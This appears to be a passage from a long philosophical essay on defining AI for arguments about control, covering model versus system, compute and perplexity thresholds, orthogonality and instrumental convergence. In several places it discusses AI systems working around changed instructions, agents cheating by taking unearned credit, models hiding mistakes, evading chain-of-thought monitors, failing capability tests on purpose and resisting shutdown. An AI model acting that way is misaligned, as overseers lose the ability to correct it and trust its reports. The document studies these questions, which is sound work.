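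Nahum and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they had motivation, and they make no claim about inner experience. Another explanation is that the models simply gave higher ratings to tasks they were good at. The study partly allows for this by asking about interest and mastery separately, but the two ratings were closely related. The models were also easy to influence. Promising a $1,000 reward raised their reported motivation, and telling them that the effort was pointless lowered both their reported motivation and the quality of their work. This is some evidence that these models do not persistently pursue a fixed goal. However, all five were fairly old by 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest agents.

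Other results from 2026 also show goals that are real but uneven. In *Push Your Agent* (2026), agents had to keep working until an outside checker had counted a required number of valid items. Frontier agents completed many of the tasks that required 50 items but did far worse on those that required 100. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined plans that models wrote while playing Risk, a board game about conquering territory. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its plans, compared with 3.1% for Claude and 0.4% for GPT-5.1. Models gained slightly more territory on average in turns when their plans mentioned the objective, but a player can pursue victory without writing about it, so the percentages are weak evidence about which models had the goal.

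Most of these experiments measure how well a model pursues a goal while its supervisors leave it alone. An author who defines AI by goal-directedness because goal-seekers may work around a correction needs an experiment in which someone withdraws a permission or changes the instructions halfway through. A model that gives up after 60 items might accept the change at once, or it might look for a way around it, as some models do.

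## Choosing the unit and the level of capability

A definition of AI needs to specify a unit, which could be a trained network, the product that a company has built around it, or a team of agents sharing the work. An experiment that withdraws a permission halfway through a task, for example, has to withdraw it from a particular unit, and a reassuring result for that unit may not hold for the others. The definition also needs to specify how capable the unit has to be before the analysis covers it. The two choices are connected because most measures of capability apply to only one kind of unit.

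### Models and systems

In the example of the gym that charged a customer twice, the same AI model was part of two AI systems, one with a browser and access to her accounts and one without. Many writers on AI use "model" and "system" interchangeably, and official definitions don't do much to distinguish them.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched three academic databases for definitions of "AI model" and "AI system". They kept 37 of the 896 papers they found and also reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Definitions of a model often described it only as part of a system, or defined a special type of model without first defining a model. Most official definitions go back to a few sources, chiefly Russell and Norvig's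 textbook and a 2019 OECD paper, so their similar wording is weak evidence that anyone has thought through the distinction between models and systems.

Sun and colleagues propose that, for today's neural networks, a model consists of the trained parameters and their architecture, which is how the network's units are connected. A system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for processing inputs and outputs. By this definition, the browser in the gym example is part of the system, as are an instruction that a company inserts before every conversation and a filter that blocks certain replies. Further training changes the model itself, because it changes the parameters.

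The distinction between a model and the system built around it can decide who is responsible for what a machine does. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the chat application AlienChat of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components they had added to the system had drawn out the behaviour. In Italy, by contrast, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data in its model's training set. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, which changed the system, but Sun and colleagues point out that the data may still have been in the model.

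The distinction between a model and a system also matters for control. People who want to understand a neural network have to study the model, because nobody can interpret its parameters. People who want to monitor or stop it mostly work on the system. A company can quickly shut down a chatbot, but the same model will keep running in every other product that uses it. If the developer has published the parameters, strangers may have copies that nobody can recall. People may therefore be able to switch off each system built on a model without being able to switch off the model itself.

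For most analyses of control, the system is a better unit than the model. A model's parameters do nothing until someone connects them to an interface, and whether the model can delete messages or spend money depends on what else it is connected to. But a definition that mentions only systems can obscure the fact that failures in different systems have a common cause. If a model has learned to conceal its mistakes, many products that use it may share the fault. An author who counts these products as separate systems will treat their failures as independent evidence, even though they come from the same model.

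### Groups of agents

Some behaviour doesn't show up when people test one system at a time. Suppose a company tests an agent by itself and finds that it almost never cheats by taking credit for a task it hasn't properly done. The company then puts 300 copies to work together, and each can see what the others get away with. If one in a hundred cheats whatever its teammates do, about three will cheat. If agents also imitate cheating that they have seen succeed, those three could turn into a hundred.

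The company can't know from the test which number to expect, because the test was of a different unit. Correcting the group would also differ from correcting one agent, since shutting down the agent that cheated first wouldn't undo what its neighbours had learned from it.

A group's boundary is harder to draw than a system's. Agents at two companies influence each other a little when they exchange emails, and if any influence counted, the unit would include most of the internet and the people who use it. A workable rule is to treat agents as one unit when people would have to correct them together to change what they do. The trading algorithms behind the Flash Crash would count as a unit under this rule. The rule therefore identifies groups whether or not their members are AI, and the author still needs to define the members.

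Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes, as one form of superintelligence, a collective in which a large number of lesser minds together far outperform any existing mind across many general domains. Such a group could reach a level of capability that none of its members had reached, and a definition that set the level only for single systems would exclude the group.

### Superintelligence and general intelligence

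The statistician I. J. Good proposed the best-known early definition of machine intelligence above the human level. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine would be better at design than the people who designed it and could design a machine better than itself. That machine could do the same, and Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion".

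This argument relies heavily on the definition, but the definition doesn't settle how large each improvement would be. If each gain were much smaller than the last, the series could continue for ever without getting very far. The definition also doesn't settle whether people could control such a machine. Good thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

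Bostrom requires a system to greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains, while Good requires it to do so in all of them. A machine that far outdid everyone at everything except comic verse would be superintelligent for Bostrom but not ultraintelligent for Good. Comic verse has no bearing on control, so Bostrom's looser wording seems better. But it also allows the exception to be machine design, in which case Good's argument for an intelligence explosion would no longer apply.

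A more serious difficulty with both definitions is that AI may become dangerous well below the level they set. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that to be very useful or very dangerous, AI "just needs to surpass enough" human capabilities. The essay describes current models as becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems. A system that could break into almost anything but was mediocre at law, medicine and physics would not be superintelligent, yet its owners could still have great trouble stopping it.

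*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single threshold with several, ranking performance against people who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one beats everybody. Below these is "Emerging", which is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. The scale applies separately to narrow systems and to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has to reach a given level on most of a wide range of cognitive tasks. The burglar in the last example might be Superhuman as a narrow system but only Competent as a general one. An author can include it by setting a lower threshold for general performance than for a few dangerous skills.

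Morris and colleagues make two other decisions in *Levels of AGI* that suit an analysis of control. They rate autonomy on a separate scale from capability, because people can choose to use a very capable system as a tool. They also rank systems by what they can do, whether or not anyone has released them, which matters for control because a dangerous system might never leave the laboratory that built it.

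*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures progress towards it with a single score. The score covers ten broad abilities drawn from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, reading and writing, visual processing, speed, and storing long-term memories. Each ability counts for 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

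Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, an AI with full marks for nine abilities and none for memory storage would score 90% and would not be AGI. If its operators gave it a file for notes, it could still carry a plan over from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such workarounds as hiding a weakness, which is fair if the question is how much of human cognition the AI itself has. But an analysis of control has to consider the whole system, including the notes. They also don't treat AGI as a measure of danger. They separately define dangerous types of AI, such as one that could engineer a pandemic or one that could keep itself running indefinitely and defend itself.

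### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers wanted a level that a developer could check without running psychological tests, so they based it on the amount of arithmetic used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if training it takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of decimal numbers). California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

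Engineers often estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training text, and then by six. A token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is just over the European line and far below the Californian one. Anyone with the two inputs can repeat the calculation. No other level discussed so far is so easy to apply, and a developer can apply this one before training starts.

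Suppose two years later engineers find a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the arithmetic. The new model needs 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations and falls below both thresholds, although it is just as hard to control. Something like this has happened. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run passing 10²⁶. According to the same article, Anthropic has argued since June that the legal threshold should be 10²⁵.

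Caputo (2025) had raised a related problem nearly two years earlier in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Laws on frontier AI largely assumed that capability came from larger scale in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, but developers were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer when it answers. Caputo also thought that gains from pretraining might be stalling. The results of 2026 contradict this, but the point about the laws doesn't depend on it.

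European law has a partial remedy. The threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can try to rebut, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below it. Officials can therefore use the number to decide where to look first, then correct it by judgement. A philosopher who copies 10²⁵ into a definition without allowing exceptions gets a much cruder test.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

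Because compute becomes a less reliable indicator of capability over time, OpenAI has proposed a measure based on the results of training instead of the compute used. In pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. If the model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three consecutive tokens that appeared, its losses in base 2 would be 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average loss, so here it is 2² = 4. This means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

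Loss also measures compression. A well-designed code can store those three tokens in 1, 2 and 3 bits, so a model that predicts a text better can pack it into a smaller file. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the intelligence in modern AI comes from training such a compressor on a very large body of data, and that other techniques mostly harness it. He therefore proposed in November that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026) describes the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Laboratories could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

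The measure is attractive because it sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, and models don't reach its ceiling as they do with ordinary benchmarks. Developers can also use it before reinforcement learning, the next stage of training, in which a model may pick up dangerous habits.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own results for 13 models since GPT-3.5 with the proposal. OpenAI measured them all on the same sample of its code, which it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. GPT-4o stood at 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.761, and an unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November, according to 机器之心. The sample is small, and the blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares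 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a worry that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and that passing each one would require proof of adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman endorsed perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

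Unlike an IQ score, perplexity is not a useful measure of capability relative to people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small models beat people at guessing the next token, and nobody would call those models superintelligent. Perplexity also applies only to systems that assign probabilities to text. A chess program or the controller of Wiener's bottle factory has no perplexity, so a definition of AI based on perplexity would exclude both, however they behaved.

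### Alike in loss but not in capability

In his reply, published on 4 December, Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but objects to using it as the basis for a limit. His main examples are OpenAI's own models. The table lists their losses and their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, using figures from 机器之心.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
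|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The capability score combines results from many benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to the method, explains that it is based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability from the same set of results, so it can compare models that have not all taken the same tests. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so o3's score of 149 does not make it 17% more capable than GPT-4o, which scores 127.

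GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are nearly identical in loss, but 22 points separate the weakest from the strongest. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, which comes after the point at which loss is measured. Anthropic's own models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, with scores of 130, 132.9 and 140.5. (That figure can't be compared with OpenAI's, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.)

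If laboratories had agreed not to build any model with a loss below 0.89, the agreement would have prohibited GPT-4.5, at 0.876, and allowed o3, at 0.902, even though o3 scores 12 points higher on capability. A limit of 145 on the capability score would have allowed GPT-4.5 and prohibited o3. Kaplan, whom Faisal quotes, explains that loss usually sets a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but a limit requires evidence that the model doesn't exceed a certain level, which a high loss doesn't provide.

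Part of the disagreement is about the unit being measured. Loss is measured on the pretrained network, before reinforcement learning changes its parameters and before anyone builds a system around it. The capability score is measured on the finished model in a particular set-up. Comparisons between companies' scores aren't quite even, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

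In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) fitted a linear formula to 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public. At a given perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. A cap on perplexity might therefore at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed laboratories, and a real cap could slow progress less than this estimate suggests, because developers would shift their effort to methods the cap didn't restrict.

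Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. A developer could change how it winds down pretraining, or add a second training objective, and end up with a worse loss but an equally good product. This would cost almost nothing, since customers don't pay for a better loss. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to some tokens that do occur, so its perplexity is infinite no matter how capable it is. Making a capability score look worse is harder, because the developer has to sell a worse product or lie about the one it has.

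Kaplan also fears that a cap would push laboratories towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller networks, which he considers more dangerous. In an automated audit of four Claude models that had similar later training, the larger pretrained models misbehaved less. Misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. The evidence is slight, as Kaplan partly concedes, because all four models come from one company and the best-behaved one also showed the most awareness that it was being tested.

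Pachocki has a better answer to the o3 example than the table suggests. *An Alien Mind* explains that OpenAI checks on its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before they act. Better pretraining weakens this check because it makes models much smarter even when they write nothing down. Much of o3's advantage over GPT-4.5 comes from written reasoning, which people can inspect. If the danger is capability that nobody can monitor, stopping GPT-4.5 first is less perverse than it looks. Kaplan replies that the models doing the monitoring will improve with pretraining too. That may be true, but it is a forecast, and neither company has shown whether those models would keep up with the ones they monitor.

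So the dispute depends on what control means. Perplexity is a fairly relevant measure, with known gaps, for someone who mainly wants to be able to monitor a machine, but those gaps are too large for someone worried about everything the machine could do. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss, and hardly anyone would say they were equally hard to control.

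### What an exact threshold gives up

A threshold of 10²⁵ training operations is easier to apply than the term "superintelligence". People who disagree about much else can look up a training run and agree on which side of the threshold it falls, whereas they could argue indefinitely about whether a system is superintelligent. But being able to measure operations or loss exactly does not show that danger begins at 10²⁵ operations, or at a loss of 0.89. Choosing either number is as much a matter of judgement as applying the vaguer term.

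Measures also tend to become less exact as they get closer to what people fear. Compute is the easiest to count but has the loosest connection with danger. Loss is more closely connected, but it depends on the sample of text and on how the model divides text into tokens. A capability index is closer still, but it depends on which benchmarks go into it. Kaplan would add direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, an ability that is very nearly the one that matters. The results of these tests depend on how ingenious the tester is, and a model capable of strategic planning could fail on purpose.

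An author who isn't writing a law can usually define AI by the vaguer condition and use the exact number as evidence that a system meets it. The definition might cover AI systems that can act for days without approval and evade the monitoring their operators rely on. The author could add that, at the end of 2026, a high score on a general capability index is a good reason to check whether a system qualifies. If somebody later builds such a system with 10²⁴ operations and an unremarkable perplexity, the definition will still cover it, and only the advice about which systems to check will need to change.

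## Checking that an argument keeps to one definition

Authors who define AI narrowly can slip back into its ordinary meaning, as Swartz warned, and the slip can make an argument invalid. Here is a short example:

1. Nobody can reliably stop AI.
2. Hospitals use AI.
3. Therefore, hospitals use something that nobody can reliably stop.

The first premise might be true of a superintelligence, and the second is true of software that reads X-rays. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises are about different machines. Philosophers call this mistake equivocation. It is easy to spot here because the conclusion is silly, but much harder to spot when many people already take the conclusion seriously.

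### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the best-known argument for fearing AI equivocates on "intelligence". They reconstruct it as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity, meaning a risk of human extinction.

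Premise 2 is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its goals can be. The name refers to the right angle between the axes of a graph, with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other. Bostrom's standard example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, and which turns everything into paperclips, including people.

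Müller and Cannon think both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Defenders of premise 1 mean general intelligence, the whole range of human cognitive abilities, which a superintelligence has more of. In premise 2, Bostrom means roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or skill at reaching given goals. So premise 2 doesn't show that every goal is possible for a generally intelligent machine. Such a machine would presumably have instrumental intelligence too, but premise 2 would apply only to that part of its intelligence, and the rest might limit its goals.

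They try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, premise 2 becomes doubtful. A person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this goal and give it up, so a machine that exceeds people at nearly everything should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, premise 1 becomes the doubtful one. Go programs are already superhuman, but they are harmless because they contain no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a game-playing machine would have to consider things outside the game, such as its electricity supply or its opponent's weaknesses. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, and a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They ask why a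 machine that could look beyond its task as a general does would not also question its goal. They find it arbitrary to suppose, as people who fear such a machine do, that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Killing all humans has negative utility".

They conclude that no sound argument of this kind exists yet, though they say they may have missed one. Instrumental AI could still do great damage if badly designed or used, but they think the control problem would then take "a very different shape".

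### The paperclip maximiser's reasons

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. His Go machine can consider the thought about killing all humans as easily as the thought about being turned off. Whether it accepts a thought depends on whether the thought is true, and more intelligence makes a machine less likely to believe falsehoods. If the machine values only wins at Go, and killing everyone wouldn't change the number of wins, then the killing has zero utility by the machine's own measure. The machine therefore rejects as false the claim that the killing has negative utility.

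Häggström makes a similar point about revising goals. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to consider preserving ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its original goal.

A paperclip maximiser would change its final goal in some exceptional cases. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts a new goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then rewrite its goal for the sake of paperclips. It can therefore reflect on its final goal, and even change it, using only instrumental intelligence.

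Häggström admits that this reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. That assumption would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* takes that possibility more seriously, arguing that a mind vastly cleverer than any human would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. Its author gives the thesis a probability of about 50%.

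Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* separates the ability to reason about morality from the desire to act on the result. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world without caring what it ought to do. Internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it. Dung answers that this is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine called killing wrong and then killed everyone without hesitation, an internalist could say that it had never made a genuine moral judgement, but that would not change what the machine did.

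Dung also points out that reinforcement learning can make a system excellent at collecting almost any reward. Some video-game agents have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game. But Dung leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce the wide abilities of a superintelligence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. In organisms they are connected, because what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive. It is less clear how far this applies to machines, because engineers choose what a network is rewarded for.

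### Whether one sense can carry both premises

Both premises can probably hold for instrumental intelligence if it means skill at reaching goals in a wide range of environments, as Legg and Hutter define it. The Go program has very little of this skill, because it has only one environment. A machine that reached its goals nearly everywhere, including where people were trying to stop it, would plausibly be out of control. Premise 2 can still hold for such a machine, because considering the electricity supply gives it new means without giving it a new end. Müller and Cannon's own example supports this reading, since the general gives up a battle to win the war without asking whether the war is worth winning.

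The repaired argument needs more support than the original seemed to. Premise 1 must now be that a machine with wide instrumental skill and a stable final goal is a realistic prospect. Evidence that language models are getting better at law, medicine and programming supports the part about skill. It is much weaker evidence for stable goals, which have been uneven in experiments on these models. Using test scores to show that a single-minded maximiser is coming therefore reintroduces the ambiguity, even if every premise uses the same definition.

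Premise 2 also shows only that harmful goals are possible. Häggström treats any probability above zero as a risk, which makes the conclusion easy to reach but not very informative. He puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at around 10% over the next hundred years, but that estimate rests on his other work. Getting such a figure from this argument would require a further premise about which goals training methods tend to produce.

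Some people might still prefer the general sense of intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) describes the purely instrumental view as a value-laden choice and suggests that working out which goals are worth pursuing could also count as intelligence. This use of the word is reasonable as long as it requires only the ability to think about goals. If "intelligent" meant actually choosing good goals, every superintelligence would be benevolent by definition, and people would need a new word for the machine Bostrom worries about.

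### Chalmers's test for verbal disputes

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers gives a method for finding out how much of a disagreement is only about words. He starts with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it. He doesn't if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once people separate these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

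Chalmers's general method is to ban the disputed word. The parties then look for a sentence that avoids the word, was part of the original dispute, and still divides them. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the world; otherwise, it was probably verbal. For disputes about what something is, he recommends a version called the "subscript gambit", which gives each side's meaning its own numbered label.

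Häggström's dispute with Müller and Cannon is only partly verbal. Banning the word "intelligence" removes the question of whether all intelligence is instrumental, but they can still disagree about the claim that a machine that could outmanoeuvre people almost everywhere might well give up a harmful final goal after reflecting on it. Häggström thinks this would happen rarely or never, outside special cases such as the threat. Müller and Cannon think anyone who denies the claim needs substantial new arguments.

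The same method works on the sentence "AI is uncontrollable". Suppose that a safety researcher asserts it and an engineer who runs a recommender system denies it. Both "AI" and "uncontrollable" need labels:

- **AI₁** is a system that can recognise attempts to stop it and plan around them.
- **AI₂** is software that learned its behaviour from data.
- **Uncontrollable₁** means that nobody can reliably stop it.
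- **Uncontrollable₂** means that nobody can fully explain what it does.

The one sentence becomes four, and each person can answer them separately.

| Restated sentence | Researcher | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| AI₁ is uncontrollable₁ | True | False, because people could isolate its hardware |
| AI₁ is uncontrollable₂ | True | True |
| AI₂ in general is uncontrollable₁ | False | False |
| AI₂ is often uncontrollable₂ | True | True |

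They disagree only about the first sentence. If the engineer had accepted it too, the whole dispute would have been only about words. Instead, they can now argue about whether isolating the hardware would work. The engineer's experience with recommenders mainly supports the third answer.

Labels can also help readers spot a false agreement. Two people might both say that AI is uncontrollable, one because nobody could stop AI₁ and the other because nobody can explain much of AI₂. They would probably discover the difference when they had to choose a remedy, since research on explaining recommenders might do little to stop a system that plans how to get around its operators.

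An author can use the test without an opponent. In the argument about hospitals, the first premise is about AI₁ and the second is about AI₂. To repair the argument, the author would have to show that the systems in hospitals can also plan around attempts to stop them, which is a checkable factual claim. Writing out the full definition wherever "AI" appears helps, including in descriptions of the evidence, where a change of meaning is easiest to miss.

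Chalmers notes that some concepts may be so basic that no other words can express the disagreement, so failing to restate it doesn't always show that it was verbal. "AI" is hardly that basic. He also notes that a verbal dispute can matter in practice, especially in law. The dispute over the bank's regression model is an example.

### AI as a maximiser of fixed goals

An author can keep to one definition throughout and still get the conclusion from the definition. Suppose that AI means a machine that maximises a fixed goal. The argument that such a machine is dangerous relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that some intermediate goals are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Staying switched on and acquiring more resources will usually help a machine achieve its goal, whether that is making paperclips, curing diseases or winning at chess. It then seems to follow that all sufficiently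 capable AI will resist being switched off.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims in this reasoning that people often conflate. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. The second, which is stronger, is that many agents would pursue power. The argument for catastrophe depends on a third, still stronger claim, that they would seek so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

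Defining AI as a maximiser of one fixed goal hides the gap between the first two claims, because it excludes, without argument, all the other values that might have restrained the machine. The first claim is also less secure than it sounds. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), nobody had yet given a satisfactory general formal argument that power is a convergent goal.

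Russell's work does not support defining AI this way. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he gives the name "standard model" to the approach in which people specify an objective and the machine optimises it, an approach he also finds in control theory, statistics and economics. He expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to gather resources and defend itself against interference, but he considers the standard model a mistake that engineers can correct. He proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. These machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do.

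A small calculation shows why the uncertainty matters. Suppose a robot has a plan that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If it lets the owner switch it off first, and the owner does so exactly when the plan is bad, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone. A robot certain that the plan was worth +10 would gain nothing by waiting, because it would expect 10 either way. The result also depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner chose wrongly half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the robot would do better to act at once.

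Russell's alternative may not work for real machines, but it shows that being AI is not the same as having a fixed objective. The argument from instrumental convergence is about machines with fixed objectives, and an author should say so in the conclusion. Russell also suggests that a more sensible definition of AI would require machines to pursue our objectives. That is a good aim for designers, but using it to choose which systems to analyse would exclude the click-maximising software that he uses as a warning.

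### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) offers a different counterexample. He imagines highly capable AI as a collection of services, each performing a limited task. A translation service could have vast knowledge of the world, but it would only translate text. Together, such services could do physics, design spacecraft and develop better AI, without anyone building a single machine that pursued a long-term goal.

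Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to challenge the usual argument. If any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, then a highly intelligent system could have the goal of translating one page, and seizing a power station wouldn't help it do that. He adds that a group of rational agents need not behave like one large agent. Some services can compete to do a task, and others can criticise the results.

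The maximiser definition does not count a collection of this kind as AI. An author who uses it could prove that AI is dangerous without discussing one of the main proposals for avoiding the danger. The neutrality test, which requires one controlled and one uncontrolled example, does not detect this problem. A chess program that maximises its chance of winning fits the definition and is easy to control, so the definition passes. The author also has to ask whether capable systems could lack the feature that the argument relies on.

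Drexler warns that services could empower malicious people, that somebody could use them to build dangerous agents, and that agent-like behaviour could emerge without anyone intending it, so he doesn't claim that services are safe by definition. He called the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" in his talk *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019). The descriptive part looks weaker now that developers sell agents for open-ended work, but the model can still serve as a counterexample to a definition because a counterexample only has to be possible.

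### AI as a tool

The opposite mistake is to define AI as a tool and infer that it is safe. If a tool is something that a person directs, then a tool that is out of control is a contradiction, and the definition fails the neutrality test. Agar's remark that people have always treated computers as tools is instead a historical claim, to which a new kind of machine could be an exception.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor avoid some of this difficulty in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by saying what kind of claim they are making. They explain that "AI is normal technology" is a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. Readers can easily merge these claims again. Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), describes AI as "a tool that humans can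 and should remain in control of". This phrase combines a claim about what is possible ("can") with a recommendation ("should"), but the fact that people ought to keep control of a machine is no evidence that they will be able to.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, objects that the essay's reasoning jumps from AI's effects arriving gradually to AI being continuous with past technologies, and from there to AI being normal. If this account is fair, labelling two senses of "normal" makes the jump easy to see. Normal₁ technology spreads gradually, and normal₂ technology stays under human control. Electricity, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, was both. An AI agent that took twenty years to spread through the world's offices would be normal₁, but it would be normal₂ only if people could still correct it at the end of that time.

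## Testing rival definitions on the same twelve systems

An author can use a definition consistently throughout an argument even if it excludes the machines the argument is about. The quickest way to detect this problem is to test the definition on particular systems, including some that its author probably never considered.

The twelve systems range from a thermostat to a superintelligence, and a few need precise descriptions because small details change the result. The spreadsheet adds up columns and has no AI features. The recommender learned from users' clicks and continues to do so. The chatbot is a language model in a chat window, with no tools and no memory of earlier conversations. The coding agent is a similar model that can write, run and change programs, and it keeps a file of notes. The team is thirty such agents working on one project. The company is an ordinary one with human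 staff, and the superintelligence is hypothetical.

Each of the five definitions needs a condition that a single system can meet or fail:

- **Human-likeness:** the system could pass for a person in a long typed conversation.
- **Rational agent:** it takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, and somebody could score how well it does. This is the broadest reading of Russell and Norvig's definition.
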